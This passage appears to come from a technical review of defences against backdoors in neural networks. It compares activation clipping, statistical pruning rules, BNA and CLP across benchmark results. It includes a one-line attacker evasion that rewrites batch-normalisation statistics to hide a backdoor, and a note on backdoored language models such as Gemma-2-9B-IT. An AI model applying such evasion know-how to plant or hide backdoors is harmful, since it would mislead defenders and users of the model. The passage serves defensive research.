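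The figures for MMBM are more surprising, because Wang and colleagues reported attack success rates of only 1.5% for the patch and 3.5% for the blended trigger. Xu and colleagues used a slightly different ResNet-18 and the default settings of a public benchmark, BackdoorBench. With 5% poisoning, MMBM left 10% to 13%. On CIFAR-100, it left less than 1% in every case, but with 10% poisoning it lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 13 points. How well clipping works against even the standard patch evidently depends on the training set-up, which a defender who receives a finished model doesn't know.

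### Networks whose activations already have limits

Wang and colleagues argue that backdoors exploit ReLU's lack of an upper limit. The *UNIT* supplement, for a different purpose, tests backdoored networks whose activation functions do have one. The patch attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with sigmoid, whose output is always between 0 and 1, and 99.98% of the time with tanh, whose output is always between −1 and 1. A patch backdoor therefore doesn't need unbounded activations. UNIT's learned caps still cut the success rates to 5.3% and 6.0%, so the trigger presumably pushed some units closer to their limits than clean images did.

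Spiking neural networks bound activations more tightly, because their neurons can output only 0 or 1. Each neuron accumulates input over time and emits a spike when the total crosses a threshold. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in spiking networks that classified hand gestures recorded by a camera that registers changes in brightness. It tested a fixed trigger, a moving trigger and a trigger generated for each input, and all three succeeded 100% of the time.

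A neuron's output in these networks cannot be abnormally large, but its input can, so Li and colleagues capped the input. Their adaptation of MMBM left attack success rates of 46.1% for the fixed trigger, 18.3% for the moving trigger and 1.4% for the generated trigger. It also reduced accuracy on clean data by 13 to 24 percentage points.

They then compared different kinds of limits, this time learned without labels. With only an upper limit, the fixed trigger still succeeded 85.8% of the time. Adding a separate lower limit reduced this to 30.4%, but clean accuracy also fell from 84.4% to 72.2%. Inputs to a spiking neuron can be negative, which makes the neuron less likely to fire. The result suggests that the trigger works partly by silencing neurons, which an upper limit can't prevent. Later work on text models also uses both upper and lower limits.

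*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses a technique related to capping, clamping features that a second network extracted from a language model's activations. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, this reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 0.6% on a news-classification task. However, clamping a feature often means holding it at a fixed value, which tests whether the feature matters but not whether its size does.

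### Clipping and ordinary overfitting

In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang and colleagues capped activations in networks that nobody had attacked but that were trained with far more images of some classes than of others. Such networks favour the common classes and often misclassify the rare ones. Capping should help them little if large activations occur only with backdoors.

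MMAC preserves the logits on clean images. This makes sense for a backdoored network, where those logits are mostly right, but in a network trained on imbalanced data they are biased. There, MMAC slightly lowered accuracy, from 73.4% to 72.6%. Maximum-margin overfitting mitigation (MMOM) therefore replaces the logit-matching term with the ordinary classification loss on a small balanced set and keeps the penalty on large leads.

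On a version of CIFAR-10 where the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, MMOM raised test accuracy from 73.4% to 81.0% without changing any weights. When half of the classes were common and the other half had a hundredth as many images, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 77.4%. The gains were much smaller when the imbalance was only tenfold. On CIFAR-100, the gains were at most 1.4 points, and in the most extreme case accuracy fell by 2.1 points. In that case, the network was trained on only five images of each rare class and learned almost nothing about most of them, so there was little learned information for clipping to uncover.

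Training for 1,000 epochs instead of 200 made the bias worse, lowering accuracy on the two rarest classes although overall accuracy rose to 75.1%. MMOM then raised overall accuracy to 82.8%. On networks trained normally with balanced data, MMOM changed accuracy by about 0.2 points or less.

These results show that clipping can correct errors that have nothing to do with a trigger, so an improvement under clipping isn't evidence of an attack. They are weaker evidence that class imbalance produces outliers, because Wang and colleagues don't measure the activations in these networks. With the penalty on large leads switched off, accuracy still reached 80.1%, about nine tenths of the full gain, so most of the benefit came from fitting the caps to balanced, labelled images. A ResNet-32 has roughly 1,100 channels, and adjusting that many caps can rebalance the classes considerably, whether or not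 any of the activations are extreme.

Networks without backdoors can also have a large lead for one class. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images while rewarding it for having the largest possible lead for the class "truck". Its accuracy of 91.4% was similar to that of a normally trained network, but their detector, which looks for a class with an unusually large maximum lead, flagged it as backdoored ($p = 1.2\times10^{-11}$).

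## Checking the statistics of pre-activations

Clipping can't undo a trigger that moves channels within their normal range. In 2022, Zheng and colleagues proposed two pruning rules that don't require the trigger to produce large values. Both target channels with the two-peaked pre-activations described earlier.

Both rules assume that each peak is Gaussian and that the two peaks are far apart only in backdoor neurons. Zheng and colleagues also assume that pruning just one neuron can noticeably weaken the backdoor, which isn't true in case B.

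### Low entropy in the poisoned training set

Entropy-based pruning is for a defender who has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which images are poisoned. They train a network on the whole set, which plants the backdoor, and then run the same images through it. For each channel they collect the pre-activations, rescale them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and compute the differential entropy

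$$h(Z) = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz,$$

where $p$ is the density of the rescaled values. Among all distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. At a variance of 1 this is about 1.419, using natural logarithms.

A mixture with two separate peaks has less entropy than a Gaussian of the same variance. Moving the peaks further apart keeps raising the variance, but the entropy stops changing once they no longer overlap. Rescaling the mixture to a variance of 1 then narrows both peaks, which lowers the entropy.

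For example, suppose a channel's clean values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its triggered values have a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, and 10% of the images are poisoned. The pooled values have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of $1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 5^2 = 3.25$. Their entropy before rescaling is about 1.734. Dividing by the standard deviation of 1.80 subtracts $\log 1.80 = 0.589$ and leaves 1.145, which is 0.274 below the Gaussian value. (The paper's formula rescales by the mean and standard deviation of the clean values alone. That would leave the entropy at 1.734, above the Gaussian value, so it appears to be a slip.)

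The rule prunes a channel if its entropy is more than $u$ standard deviations below the average for its layer. Like CLP's threshold, it can flag only a small share of the channels in any layer.

Two peaks can also appear without a backdoor. A tenth of the images in CIFAR-10 are trucks, so a channel that responds only to trucks could have the same distribution as the one in the example. Entropy can't distinguish a truck detector from a trigger detector, and pruning the truck detector would hurt clean accuracy.

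### Recorded statistics and clean images

The batch-normalisation rule suits the usual defender, who has a finished model and a few clean images. If some of the training images were poisoned, the mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ that batch normalisation recorded for each channel describe the mixture. The defender measures the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ on clean images and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Treating both as Gaussian gives

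$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac12 .$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of statistics agree. The rule prunes channels whose divergence is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's average. A truck detector causes less trouble here if the clean images include enough trucks, because trucks then contribute to both sets of statistics.

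In the example, the recorded mean is 0.5 and the recorded variance 3.25, so the divergence is

$$0.589 + \frac{1 + 0.25}{6.5} - 0.5 \approx 0.28.$$

The squared difference in means contributes only 0.04 of this. The rest comes from the larger recorded variance.

Real divergences can be much smaller, partly because the recorded statistics cover every position in a channel's grid, whereas Zheng and colleagues saw the two peaks when they took only the highest value from each image. Suppose a small patch shifts only one of the 16 positions in a 4 × 4 grid. At 10% poisoning, about 0.6% of the values then come from the second peak, and the divergence falls to 0.005. In one late layer of a network with a patch backdoor, the largest measured divergences were around 0.002, compared with about 0.8 in a network with a blended trigger. The rule could still find the patch channels because it compares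 each channel with the rest of its layer.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* objects that the paper demonstrates the mismatch for only one filter and doesn't give the distribution of divergences across all layers. This is limited evidence that the rule can separate the filters in every layer. The paper's supplement has plots for a few layers, but not for whole networks.

The rule also has to trust numbers that came with the model. An attacker can replace the recorded statistics with clean ones and compensate by changing the layer's learned scale and offset to

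$$\gamma' = \gamma\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}, \qquad \beta' = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mu-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}.$$

The layer's output for each input is then unchanged, so the backdoor works as before, but the divergence is zero. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It doesn't affect the entropy rule, which measures the pre-activations directly.

### Why rare poisoning weakens the signal

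If the attacker in the example poisons only 1% of the images, the recorded mean is 0.05 and the recorded variance is about 1.25. The divergence drops from 0.28 to 0.012, although the trigger moves the channel just as far as before.

The drop is steep because the divergence depends on the squares of the changes in mean and variance. Let $\rho$ be the poisoning rate and $d$ the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations of the clean values. When $\rho$ is small, the mean shifts by $\rho d$ and the variance grows by about $\rho d^2$, which gives

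$$D \approx \frac{\rho^2 d^2}{2} + \frac{\rho^2 d^4}{4}.$$

In this limit, poisoning a tenth as many images makes the divergence a hundred times smaller. The entropy signal falls less, from 0.274 to about 0.057 in the example, because the defender sees the whole distribution, including its small second peak.

A weak signal must also be distinguishable from sampling error. If the defender estimates a channel's mean and variance from $n$ independent values, chance alone produces an average divergence of about $1/n$, with a standard deviation of about the same size. With $u = 3$, the threshold is then around $4/n$, or 0.4 for 10 values and 0.008 for 500. The signal of 0.012 would exceed the threshold only with several hundred values. Each image supplies a grid of values per channel, so ten images provide more information than ten independent values, though neighbouring positions are correlated.

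A larger separation can offset rarer poisoning. At 1% poisoning, moving the triggered mean from 5 to 10 raises the divergence from 0.012 to 0.098. This could matter in practice, since Tajalli and colleagues found that the patch trigger changed channels more when poisoning was rarer.

### Results of the two pruning rules

Zheng and colleagues tested both rules on ResNet-18 networks with 10% of the training data poisoned. They used $u = 3$ on CIFAR-10 and $u = 4$ on Tiny ImageNet. They gave the batch-normalisation rule 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Tiny ImageNet. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

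| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, entropy | CIFAR-10, batch norm. | Tiny ImageNet, no defence | Tiny ImageNet, entropy | Tiny ImageNet, batch norm. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one target | 100.00 | 0.86 | 1.60 | 97.38 | 0.86 | 1.60 |
| Patch, next class | 93.89 | 0.61 | 0.72 | – | – | – |
| Clean-label | 98.83 | 0.91 | 7.03 | 56.58 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| WaNet | 99.67 | 2.80 | 3.39 | 99.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
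| Blended | 99.62 | 2.24 | 2.71 | 99.83 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Reflection | 98.40 | 8.90 | 6.48 | 80.61 | 17.07 | 23.79 |
| Input-aware | 97.91 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 98.28 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SSBA | – | – | – | 99.78 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

On CIFAR-10, every attack's success rate fell to 8.90% or less, and clean accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy dropped by at most 2.3 percentage points. (The patch results after pruning are identical on the two datasets to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.) The paper doesn't report recovered accuracy.

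The reflection attack was the hardest to remove. On Tiny ImageNet it still succeeded 17.07% of the time after entropy-based pruning and 23.79% after the batch-normalisation rule. Adversarial neuron pruning, which looks for neurons whose perturbation causes errors, reduced the attack's success rate to 0.21% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. So pruning could remove this backdoor, but the statistical rules didn't find enough of the right channels, possibly because the clean and triggered values are too close together, as the earlier measurements suggested.

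The batch-normalisation rule worked with only ten clean images against the patch, clean-label and blended attacks on CIFAR-10. Using more images mainly made the results less variable, except against the reflection attack. With 500 images, the rule took 0.39 seconds, compared with 10.69 seconds for the entropy rule, because it only measures a mean and a variance per channel.

Zheng and colleagues also lowered the threshold gradually to find how many neurons each rule had to prune before the attack success rate fell below 10%. On CIFAR-10, the batch-normalisation rule had to prune between 2 and 71 neurons, depending on the attack, and the entropy rule between 2 and 79. These are few for a network with 4,800 convolutional channels. But the two rules often pruned neurons in a different order. For the reflection attack, the batch-normalisation rule had to prune only 6, while the entropy rule had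 to prune 79.

The effect of rarer poisoning was less uniform than the example suggests. At 1% poisoning, the reflection attack kept a success rate of 24.1% after entropy-based pruning and 21.2% after pruning with the batch-normalisation rule. Clean-label poisoning was too weak to work at 1%, but at 5% it kept success rates of 15.9% and 12.1%, respectively. The blended trigger's success rate was still below 2.5% under both rules at 1% poisoning. At the same poisoning rate, WaNet's success rate rose to 14.2% under the entropy rule and fell slightly to 1.2% under the batch-normalisation rule. The separation between the peaks evidently changes with the poisoning rate too, so the rate alone doesn't determine the signal.

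*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from tests at poisoning rates between 0.1% and 10%. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that the performance of both rules varied greatly between attacks, which they attribute to activation distributions that vary with the trigger and the poisoning rate. The entropy rule's threshold also strongly affected attack success and clean accuracy, whereas Zheng and colleagues had reported a wide range of workable thresholds, with values around 3 suiting most of their CIFAR-10 attacks.

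### Moving activations back instead of pruning channels

*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* describes batch normalization alteration (BNA), which keeps every channel and tries to undo the shift the trigger causes. BNA builds on the paper's theorem about closing the gap between clean and triggered distributions. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation*.

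BNA needs triggered images, which the defender doesn't have, so it first estimates the trigger. For each ordered pair of classes, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network classify most clean images of one class as the other. A backdoor lets a small change move images into the target class, so an unusually small change suggests an attack and identifies the target. If no pair has an unusually small change, BNA doesn't modify the network.

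If BNA finds a target class, it adds the estimated trigger to clean images and compares their activations with those of the clean originals. For each channel, it divides the range of activations into intervals of width 0.1 and counts how many values from each set of images fall into each interval. It then adjusts the channel's batch normalisation mean and standard deviation by gradient descent to make the two histograms as similar as possible. Counting is a step function with no useful gradient, so BNA replaces each count with a smooth approximation. The network's weights stay fixed, so in a ResNet-18 BNA adjusts fewer than 10,000 numbers rather than about 11 million.

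BNA also keeps the original network, because the corrected settings would distort clean images. It uses the original network's prediction unless that prediction is the suspected target class. In that case, it runs the image through the corrected copy and uses that prediction instead.

The defender in the CIFAR-10 experiments had 100 clean images per class. The table gives results as percentages for attacks with a single target class. The blended trigger here is a cartoon mixed into the whole image, and the sinusoidal trigger adds regular stripes.

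| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, BNA | Recovered accuracy, BNA | Clean accuracy, BNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.73 | 1.39 | 88.35 | 90.32 |
| Chessboard | 96.85 | 1.27 | 87.87 | 90.72 |
| Single pixel | 89.12 | 1.04 | 88.63 | 90.58 |
| WaNet | 91.53 | 0.41 | 85.30 | 89.45 |
| Clean-label | 93.04 | 5.94 | 80.57 | 89.67 |
| Blended | 97.31 | 12.83 | 62.52 | 89.42 |
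| Sinusoidal | 99.91 | 1.58 | 33.57 | 87.16 |

For the first four triggers, recovered accuracy comes within about 4 points of clean accuracy, so the network can nearly always recognise the object once BNA has corrected the shift. With the sinusoidal trigger, the attack rarely succeeds after the correction, but about two thirds of the triggered images still get a wrong label. The estimated trigger may differ too much from the real one, or the stripes may hide some of the evidence for the true class.

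Even with only 10 clean images per class, BNA reduced the patch's success rate to 1.85%, with a recovered accuracy of 88.07%. On CIFAR-100, the chessboard trigger still succeeded 5.2% of the time, and recovered accuracy was 58.8%, about 10 points below clean accuracy.

Average clean accuracy does not show the harm to the target class. In the tests that had one target class and used the patch, chessboard, single-pixel, WaNet or two other small triggers, the corrected copy disagreed with the original on 11% to 20% of clean images from that class. BNA treated these images as triggered and changed their predicted labels.

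### Separation without abnormal size

The chessboard result matters most for the question of magnitude. MMAC, the tighter of the two clipping methods, left this trigger with a success rate of 26.2% and a recovered accuracy of 52.1%, whereas BNA achieved 1.3% and 87.9%. BNA's general design allows upper and lower limits on activations, but in these experiments it adjusted only means and standard deviations, so its correction succeeded without any caps.

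The comparison is inexact because BNA's chessboard changed pixels by 2/255 instead of 3/255, and BNA used an estimate of the trigger, which clipping doesn't use. Some retraining methods also removed the chessboard backdoor in the same experiments. But earlier plots showed that this trigger barely raises the highest activations, so a consistent shift within the normal range could plausibly explain BNA's success.

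The success of the pruning rules shows that channels with separated distributions matter to many backdoors. Like any pruning result, though, it doesn't show whether those channels' responses were abnormally large. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the rules on the chessboard.

The divergence measures the shift relative to a channel's own spread. If clean values vary by 0.01 and the trigger shifts them by 0.05, the divergence at 10% poisoning is 0.28, the same as in the example where clean values vary by 1 and the trigger shifts them by 5. If clean values vary by 10, a shift of 5 gives only 0.001. A channel with tiny activations can therefore stand out while one with a much larger absolute shift does not.

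Even if the trigger moves the mean by only 2 standard deviations instead of 5, the divergence is 0.036, three times the signal in the 1% example. But 84% of the triggered values are then below 3, within the range that contains nearly all clean values.

The divergence and the entropy are the same whether a trigger raises a channel's pre-activation by 5 or lowers it by 5, but the two cases may need different repairs. Suppose a channel supports the true class with a pre-activation of 3, and the trigger lowers it to −2, which ReLU turns into 0. An upper cap would not change this value. Pruning the channel would remove its evidence from clean images too, while adding 5 would return the pre-activation to 3.

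Small shifts across many channels can be easier to detect together. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, measures how far an image's features are from the clean average in the layer before the classifier, using the squared Mahalanobis distance

$$s(h) = (h-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu),$$

where $h$ is the list of features and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are their mean and covariance on clean images. If the features are uncorrelated, this is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, each measured in that feature's standard deviations. In case B, suppose the 100 channels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the trigger raises each by 0.5. The average score is 100 on clean images, with a standard deviation of about 14 if the values are Gaussian, but 200 on triggered ones. The combined score exposes the trigger even though no single channel does.

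Yu's method flags an image when its score exceeds a threshold that 10% of clean images also exceed, then replaces its features with the average for clean images outside the target class. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate across the patch, blended, WaNet and sinusoidal triggers to 7.1%. The published setting replaces the features completely, so every flagged image gets the same features and therefore the same label. This can block the attacker's label, but it can't recover the true classes.

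Yu also found that knowing how a trigger changes the features doesn't guarantee a repair. Yu used matching clean and triggered images, which a real defender wouldn't have, to find the main directions of change and delete them from the features. WaNet still succeeded 68.3% of the time, the blended trigger 88.8% and the sinusoidal trigger 94.1%. Deleting a direction changes the prediction only if it reverses the target logit's lead over the next-highest logit. BNA instead shifts activations towards their clean values throughout the network.

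The distance-based method also failed against some attacks, including WaNet and backdoors trained to keep triggered features compact. If a triggered image's features stay close enough to the clean average, the image scores below the threshold and keeps the attacker's label.

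## Later tests on a common benchmark

Most of the results so far come from the researchers who proposed each defence, who also chose the attacks, networks and settings for testing it. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences, and found that the papers' tests are hard to compare. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Most tests used visible patches and mislabelled training images. Few included clean-label attacks, and almost none included an attacker who knew about the defence.

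The review also includes more than 3,000 new experiments, with five attacks, three datasets and four architectures. The defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up. CLP, which prunes channels with high Lipschitz bounds, was originally tested more thoroughly than many defences, since its tests covered clean-label poisoning and running time. But those tests used only small images and didn't measure CLP's effect on a network without a backdoor.

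### What BackdoorBench measures

A shared benchmark takes some of these choices away from the people proposing a defence. BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, supplies common code for attacks and defences. Its 2024 edition tested 16 defences against 12 attacks on four datasets and four architectures, at five poisoning rates, in 11,492 evaluations.

The benchmark reports recovered accuracy, which the papers on CLP and on the statistical pruning rules leave out. With 5% of the training data poisoned, attack success rate and recovered accuracy added up to nearly 100% for most pairs of attack and defence on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs. On these datasets, when a defence stopped the network from giving a triggered image the attacker's label, the network usually gave it the correct one. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet the sum was mostly well below 100%, which Wu and colleagues attribute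 to the larger number of classes. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because a normally trained network classified only 57.8% of clean Tiny ImageNet images correctly. Even a perfect repair would therefore leave the sum at about 58%.

BackdoorBench also combines two of its measures into one score, the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\text{ACC}}) + 1}{2},$$

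where the two differences are the falls in attack success rate and in clean accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Suppose a defence ruins a CIFAR-10 network so badly that it labels every image "truck", while the attacker's target is "bird". If the attack success rate was 95% and clean accuracy was 91%, the score is $(0.95 - 0.81 + 1)/2 = 0.57$, which is better than leaving the network alone. The separate figures are more informative than the rating.

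In most cases on CIFAR-10, attacks were more successful after CLP when the attacker had poisoned more of the data. Wu and colleagues suggest that CLP is more affected by the backdoor's strength because it uses no images. But the attack also weakens without a defence as poisoning becomes rarer. In one set of BackdoorBench networks, the patch's success rate without a defence was 95% at 10% poisoning, 75% at 1% and 1% at 0.1%, so much of the trend would appear even if CLP did nothing. The trend is therefore weak evidence that rarer poisoning produces more extreme channels, which CLP would find more easily.

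The results of the two statistical pruning rules varied greatly between attacks in the benchmark. Both rules also depend on batch normalisation, so they can't be applied directly to architectures without it, such as the benchmark's vision transformer.

None of the 27 defences implemented in the 2024 edition caps activations. The closest to an outside test of clipping is a comparison by Xu, Gu and Sakurai, who ran MMBM with BackdoorBench's default settings while developing their own method. As described earlier, MMBM was much less effective against the patch there than in its inventors' tests.

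### Two successes in sixteen

CLP's results vary even more. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CLP with six other defences under BackdoorBench's default settings, which include 10% poisoning and a PreAct-ResNet18 network. Two of its authors, Li Liu and Jianze Li, had also co-written the CLP paper, so the team already knew the method.

A defence counted as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 20% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 10 points. The 16 cases were seven attacks on CIFAR-10, five on Tiny ImageNet and four on CIFAR-100. The table gives the number of successes, the average attack success rate on each dataset and the average loss of clean accuracy over all 16 cases. Reconstructive neuron pruning makes the network forget its clean images, then relearn them, and uses the relearning to find backdoor neurons. The last row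 shows the paper's own method, optimal transport-based backdoor repairing (OTBR).

| Defence | Uses clean images | Successes | Attack success, CIFAR-10 (%) | Attack success, Tiny ImageNet (%) | Attack success, CIFAR-100 (%) | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 97.15 | 99.21 | 95.25 | – |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 8 | 58.74 | 52.91 | 6.77 | 1.51 |
| Neural attention distillation | Yes | 9 | 36.21 | 12.14 | 30.31 | 2.64 |
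| Adversarial neuron pruning | Yes | 10 | 36.54 | 20.30 | 9.91 | 2.55 |
| I-BAU | Yes | 5 | 19.41 | 85.19 | 39.51 | 3.87 |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | Yes | 7 | 19.43 | 0.00 | 23.20 | 12.17 |
| CLP | No | 2 | 75.02 | 80.82 | 90.69 | 3.73 |
| OTBR | No | 16 | 5.82 | 0.82 | 3.42 | 2.97 |

CLP succeeded against only two attacks, reducing the success rate of the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 to 2.17% and that of the Trojan attack on Tiny ImageNet to 8.39%. The CLP paper had reported an average attack success rate below 3% after pruning on both datasets, though for a somewhat different set of attacks.

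The criterion is lenient about attacks, since a backdoor that works 19% of the time counts as removed, but it is stricter about clean accuracy. Reconstructive neuron pruning reduced every attack on Tiny ImageNet to 0% success, but it passed in only one of the five cases because average clean accuracy fell from 56.3% to 28.4%. The criterion doesn't require the model to classify triggered images correctly, and Lin and colleagues don't report accuracy on those images.

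The ten successes of adversarial neuron pruning may also overstate how well it works. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) audited BackdoorBench in *TARE* and found that the benchmark's version of this defence chooses the pruning threshold using attack success on the test set, which a real defender can't do. With a rule that didn't use attack success, the defence's loss of clean accuracy on nearly unpoisoned control networks rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points.

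### Why CLP's results differ

The fixed patch on CIFAR-10 is the easiest case to trace because several papers report CLP results for it. The extended 2024 preprint of the OTBR paper, also titled *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, includes an additional test on an ordinary ResNet-18. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* reports results from a different group.

| Source | Network | Data poisoned | Attack success before CLP (%) | Attack success after CLP (%) | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
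|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 10% | 100.00 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| Lin and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 95.03 | 77.50 | 1.26 |
| *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, extended version | ResNet-18 | 10% | 94.80 | 9.02 | 0.23 |
| *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* | ResNet-18 | 5% | 100.00 | 49.02 | 4.14 |

The second and third rows come closest to a controlled comparison. Without a defense, the two networks had almost the same clean accuracy and attack success rate, but CLP failed on one and worked on the other, so architecture seems to matter a great deal. However, each row is a single figure with no measure of spread, and retraining a network with a different random seed can noticeably change its highest channel bound.

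The order of the layers may be the reason. Zheng and colleagues assume that batch normalisation comes directly after a convolution, so that CLP can fold the two together. PreAct-ResNet18 puts normalisation and ReLU before each convolution. Each block has two convolutions. Normalisation still follows the first, but the output of the second is added to a copy of the block's input, called the shortcut, before the next normalisation. An implementation of CLP written for the standard order might pair a convolution with the wrong statistics unless it is adapted.

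Even a sensible pairing could hide a backdoor channel. In the earlier folding example, one channel's weights became ten times as large as another's because its output varied a tenth as much. Suppose the two outputs have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and each is added to an independent shortcut signal with a standard deviation of 1. The sums have standard deviations of $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$ and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$, so folding makes the first channel's weights only 1.4 times as large as the second's. A trigger detector whose output varies little on clean images would then stand out much less.

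This explanation is conjecture. The ResNet-18 comparison changes the whole architecture, and Lin and colleagues neither isolate the layer order nor describe how they adapted CLP to it. The order also can't explain every result. VGG19-BN has the standard order of convolution followed by normalisation, yet the Trojan attack on it still succeeded 99.7% of the time after CLP. On PreAct-ResNet18, CLP removed the input-aware backdoor.

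Results in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* also suggest that something besides layer order is involved. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, CLP reduced the success rates of 9 of 12 attacks to below 20%, including the blended trigger (0.5%) and WaNet (2.1%). The patch was one of the three exceptions, although Zheng and colleagues had reported a success rate of 6.4% after CLP at the same poisoning rate. CLP brought 6 of 8 attacks below 20% on the German traffic signs, but only 1 of 8 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On that subset, WaNet still succeeded 99.8% of the time and the patch 64.9%, even though pruning had lowered the clean accuracy of the network with the patch backdoor by 9.9 points.

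#### The threshold

A badly chosen threshold $u$ could also explain some failures. Zheng and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of values worked, but Wu and colleagues found that both clean accuracy and attack success depended strongly on $u$ for patch and blended backdoors in PreAct-ResNet18. BackdoorBench's *defense.clp* documentation describes a setting for $u$, as well as a minimum, a maximum and a number of values to try. Lin and colleagues don't state which value they used.

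On Tiny ImageNet, CLP lowered average clean accuracy by only 0.12 points, and four of the five attacks still succeeded at least 97% of the time. The small drop suggests that pruning removed little that the network needed, so a lower threshold might have removed more of the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

Against WaNet, CLP lowered clean accuracy by 9.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 38.1 points on CIFAR-100, but the attack still succeeded 78.4% and 83.5% of the time. CLP had already removed channels that mattered for ordinary recognition, so a lower threshold would do more damage. A higher threshold would spare more channels, but there is no obvious reason it would weaken the backdoor more.

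*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested a range of thresholds $u$ on pretrained networks adapted to a new task. The backdoor could come from the pretrained network, the new training data or both. No tested value of $u$ gave both a low attack success rate and high accuracy in any of these scenarios. This suggests that the threshold isn't the complete explanation, but the experiment also applied CLP to non-convolutional parts of the network, which Zheng and colleagues hadn't designed it for.

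#### The training recipe

Zheng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 150 epochs, starting from a learning rate of 0.1, while BackdoorBench's default is 100 epochs. Training choices can affect the size of a filter's weights, so they could plausibly determine whether a backdoor channel stands out. But the ResNet-18 that CLP repaired in the extended OTBR paper was also trained with BackdoorBench's recipe. The recipe alone therefore doesn't make CLP fail on the patch, although it might in combination with the architecture.

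*TARE* reports a related result for fine-tuning. With the same fine-tuning settings, the patch's success rate fell to 1.5% in BackdoorBench's networks but only to 37% in networks that Xu and colleagues trained. Fine-tuning brought it to 5% or lower in all 11 of BackdoorBench's networks but in only one of the other eight. The two sets of networks also differed in architecture and poisoning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training recipe. It also doesn't test CLP, but it shows that a defence can work reliably on patch backdoors in one set of networks and fail on those in another.

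The audit also found that, for WaNet, BppAttack and the input-aware attack, BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction in the learning rate for epoch 100, when training ends. The rate therefore never falls, and the networks finish with lower clean accuracy. Changing only the schedule raised the accuracy of nearly unpoisoned WaNet control networks from 91.5% to 94.2%. Fine-tuning can raise the accuracy of such an undertrained network, which makes the defence appear to do no harm to clean accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, for example, neural attention distillation raised clean accuracy on WaNet from 91.3% to 93.2%.

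The faulty schedule can't be why CLP failed on the patch network, because BackdoorBench trains that network with a normal schedule. It may not explain the WaNet result either, because CLP repaired the input-aware network, which had the same faulty schedule.

### What a failed defence shows

A backdoor may survive CLP because it doesn't depend on any unusual channels, or because CLP missed the channels it depends on. CLP can miss channels whose weights are ordinary in size, or channels with large weights if their layer has too many of them.

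Lin and colleagues' own method helps to separate these possibilities because they applied a different index to the same networks. They feed the network random noise with random labels and adjust the weights for 20 steps to increase its errors. For each neuron they then compute

$$\text{NWC} = \|\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}\|_1,$$

the total change in its weights, and prune the 5% of neurons with the largest changes. They had found that neurons whose weights change most in this procedure also tend to change most when the network unlearns poisoned images.

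Pruning these neurons reduced the patch's success rate from 95.0% to 1.6%, although clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 85.0%. The blended trigger's success rate fell from 99.9% to 4.7%. With CLP, the success rates of these two attacks had been 77.5% and 99.7%. So both backdoors depended on a small share of the neurons, and CLP failed to find enough of them. However, a neuron whose weights change a lot during unlearning does not necessarily respond unusually strongly to the trigger.

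Clean accuracy fell much more for some attacks. With SSBA, pruning cut the attack success rate to 0.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.9% to 40.6%. Many of the pruned neurons must also have helped classify clean inputs. OTBR therefore matches the neurons of the pruned network to those of the original and averages the two sets of weights, which raised clean accuracy to 85.3%, with an attack success rate of 9.5%.

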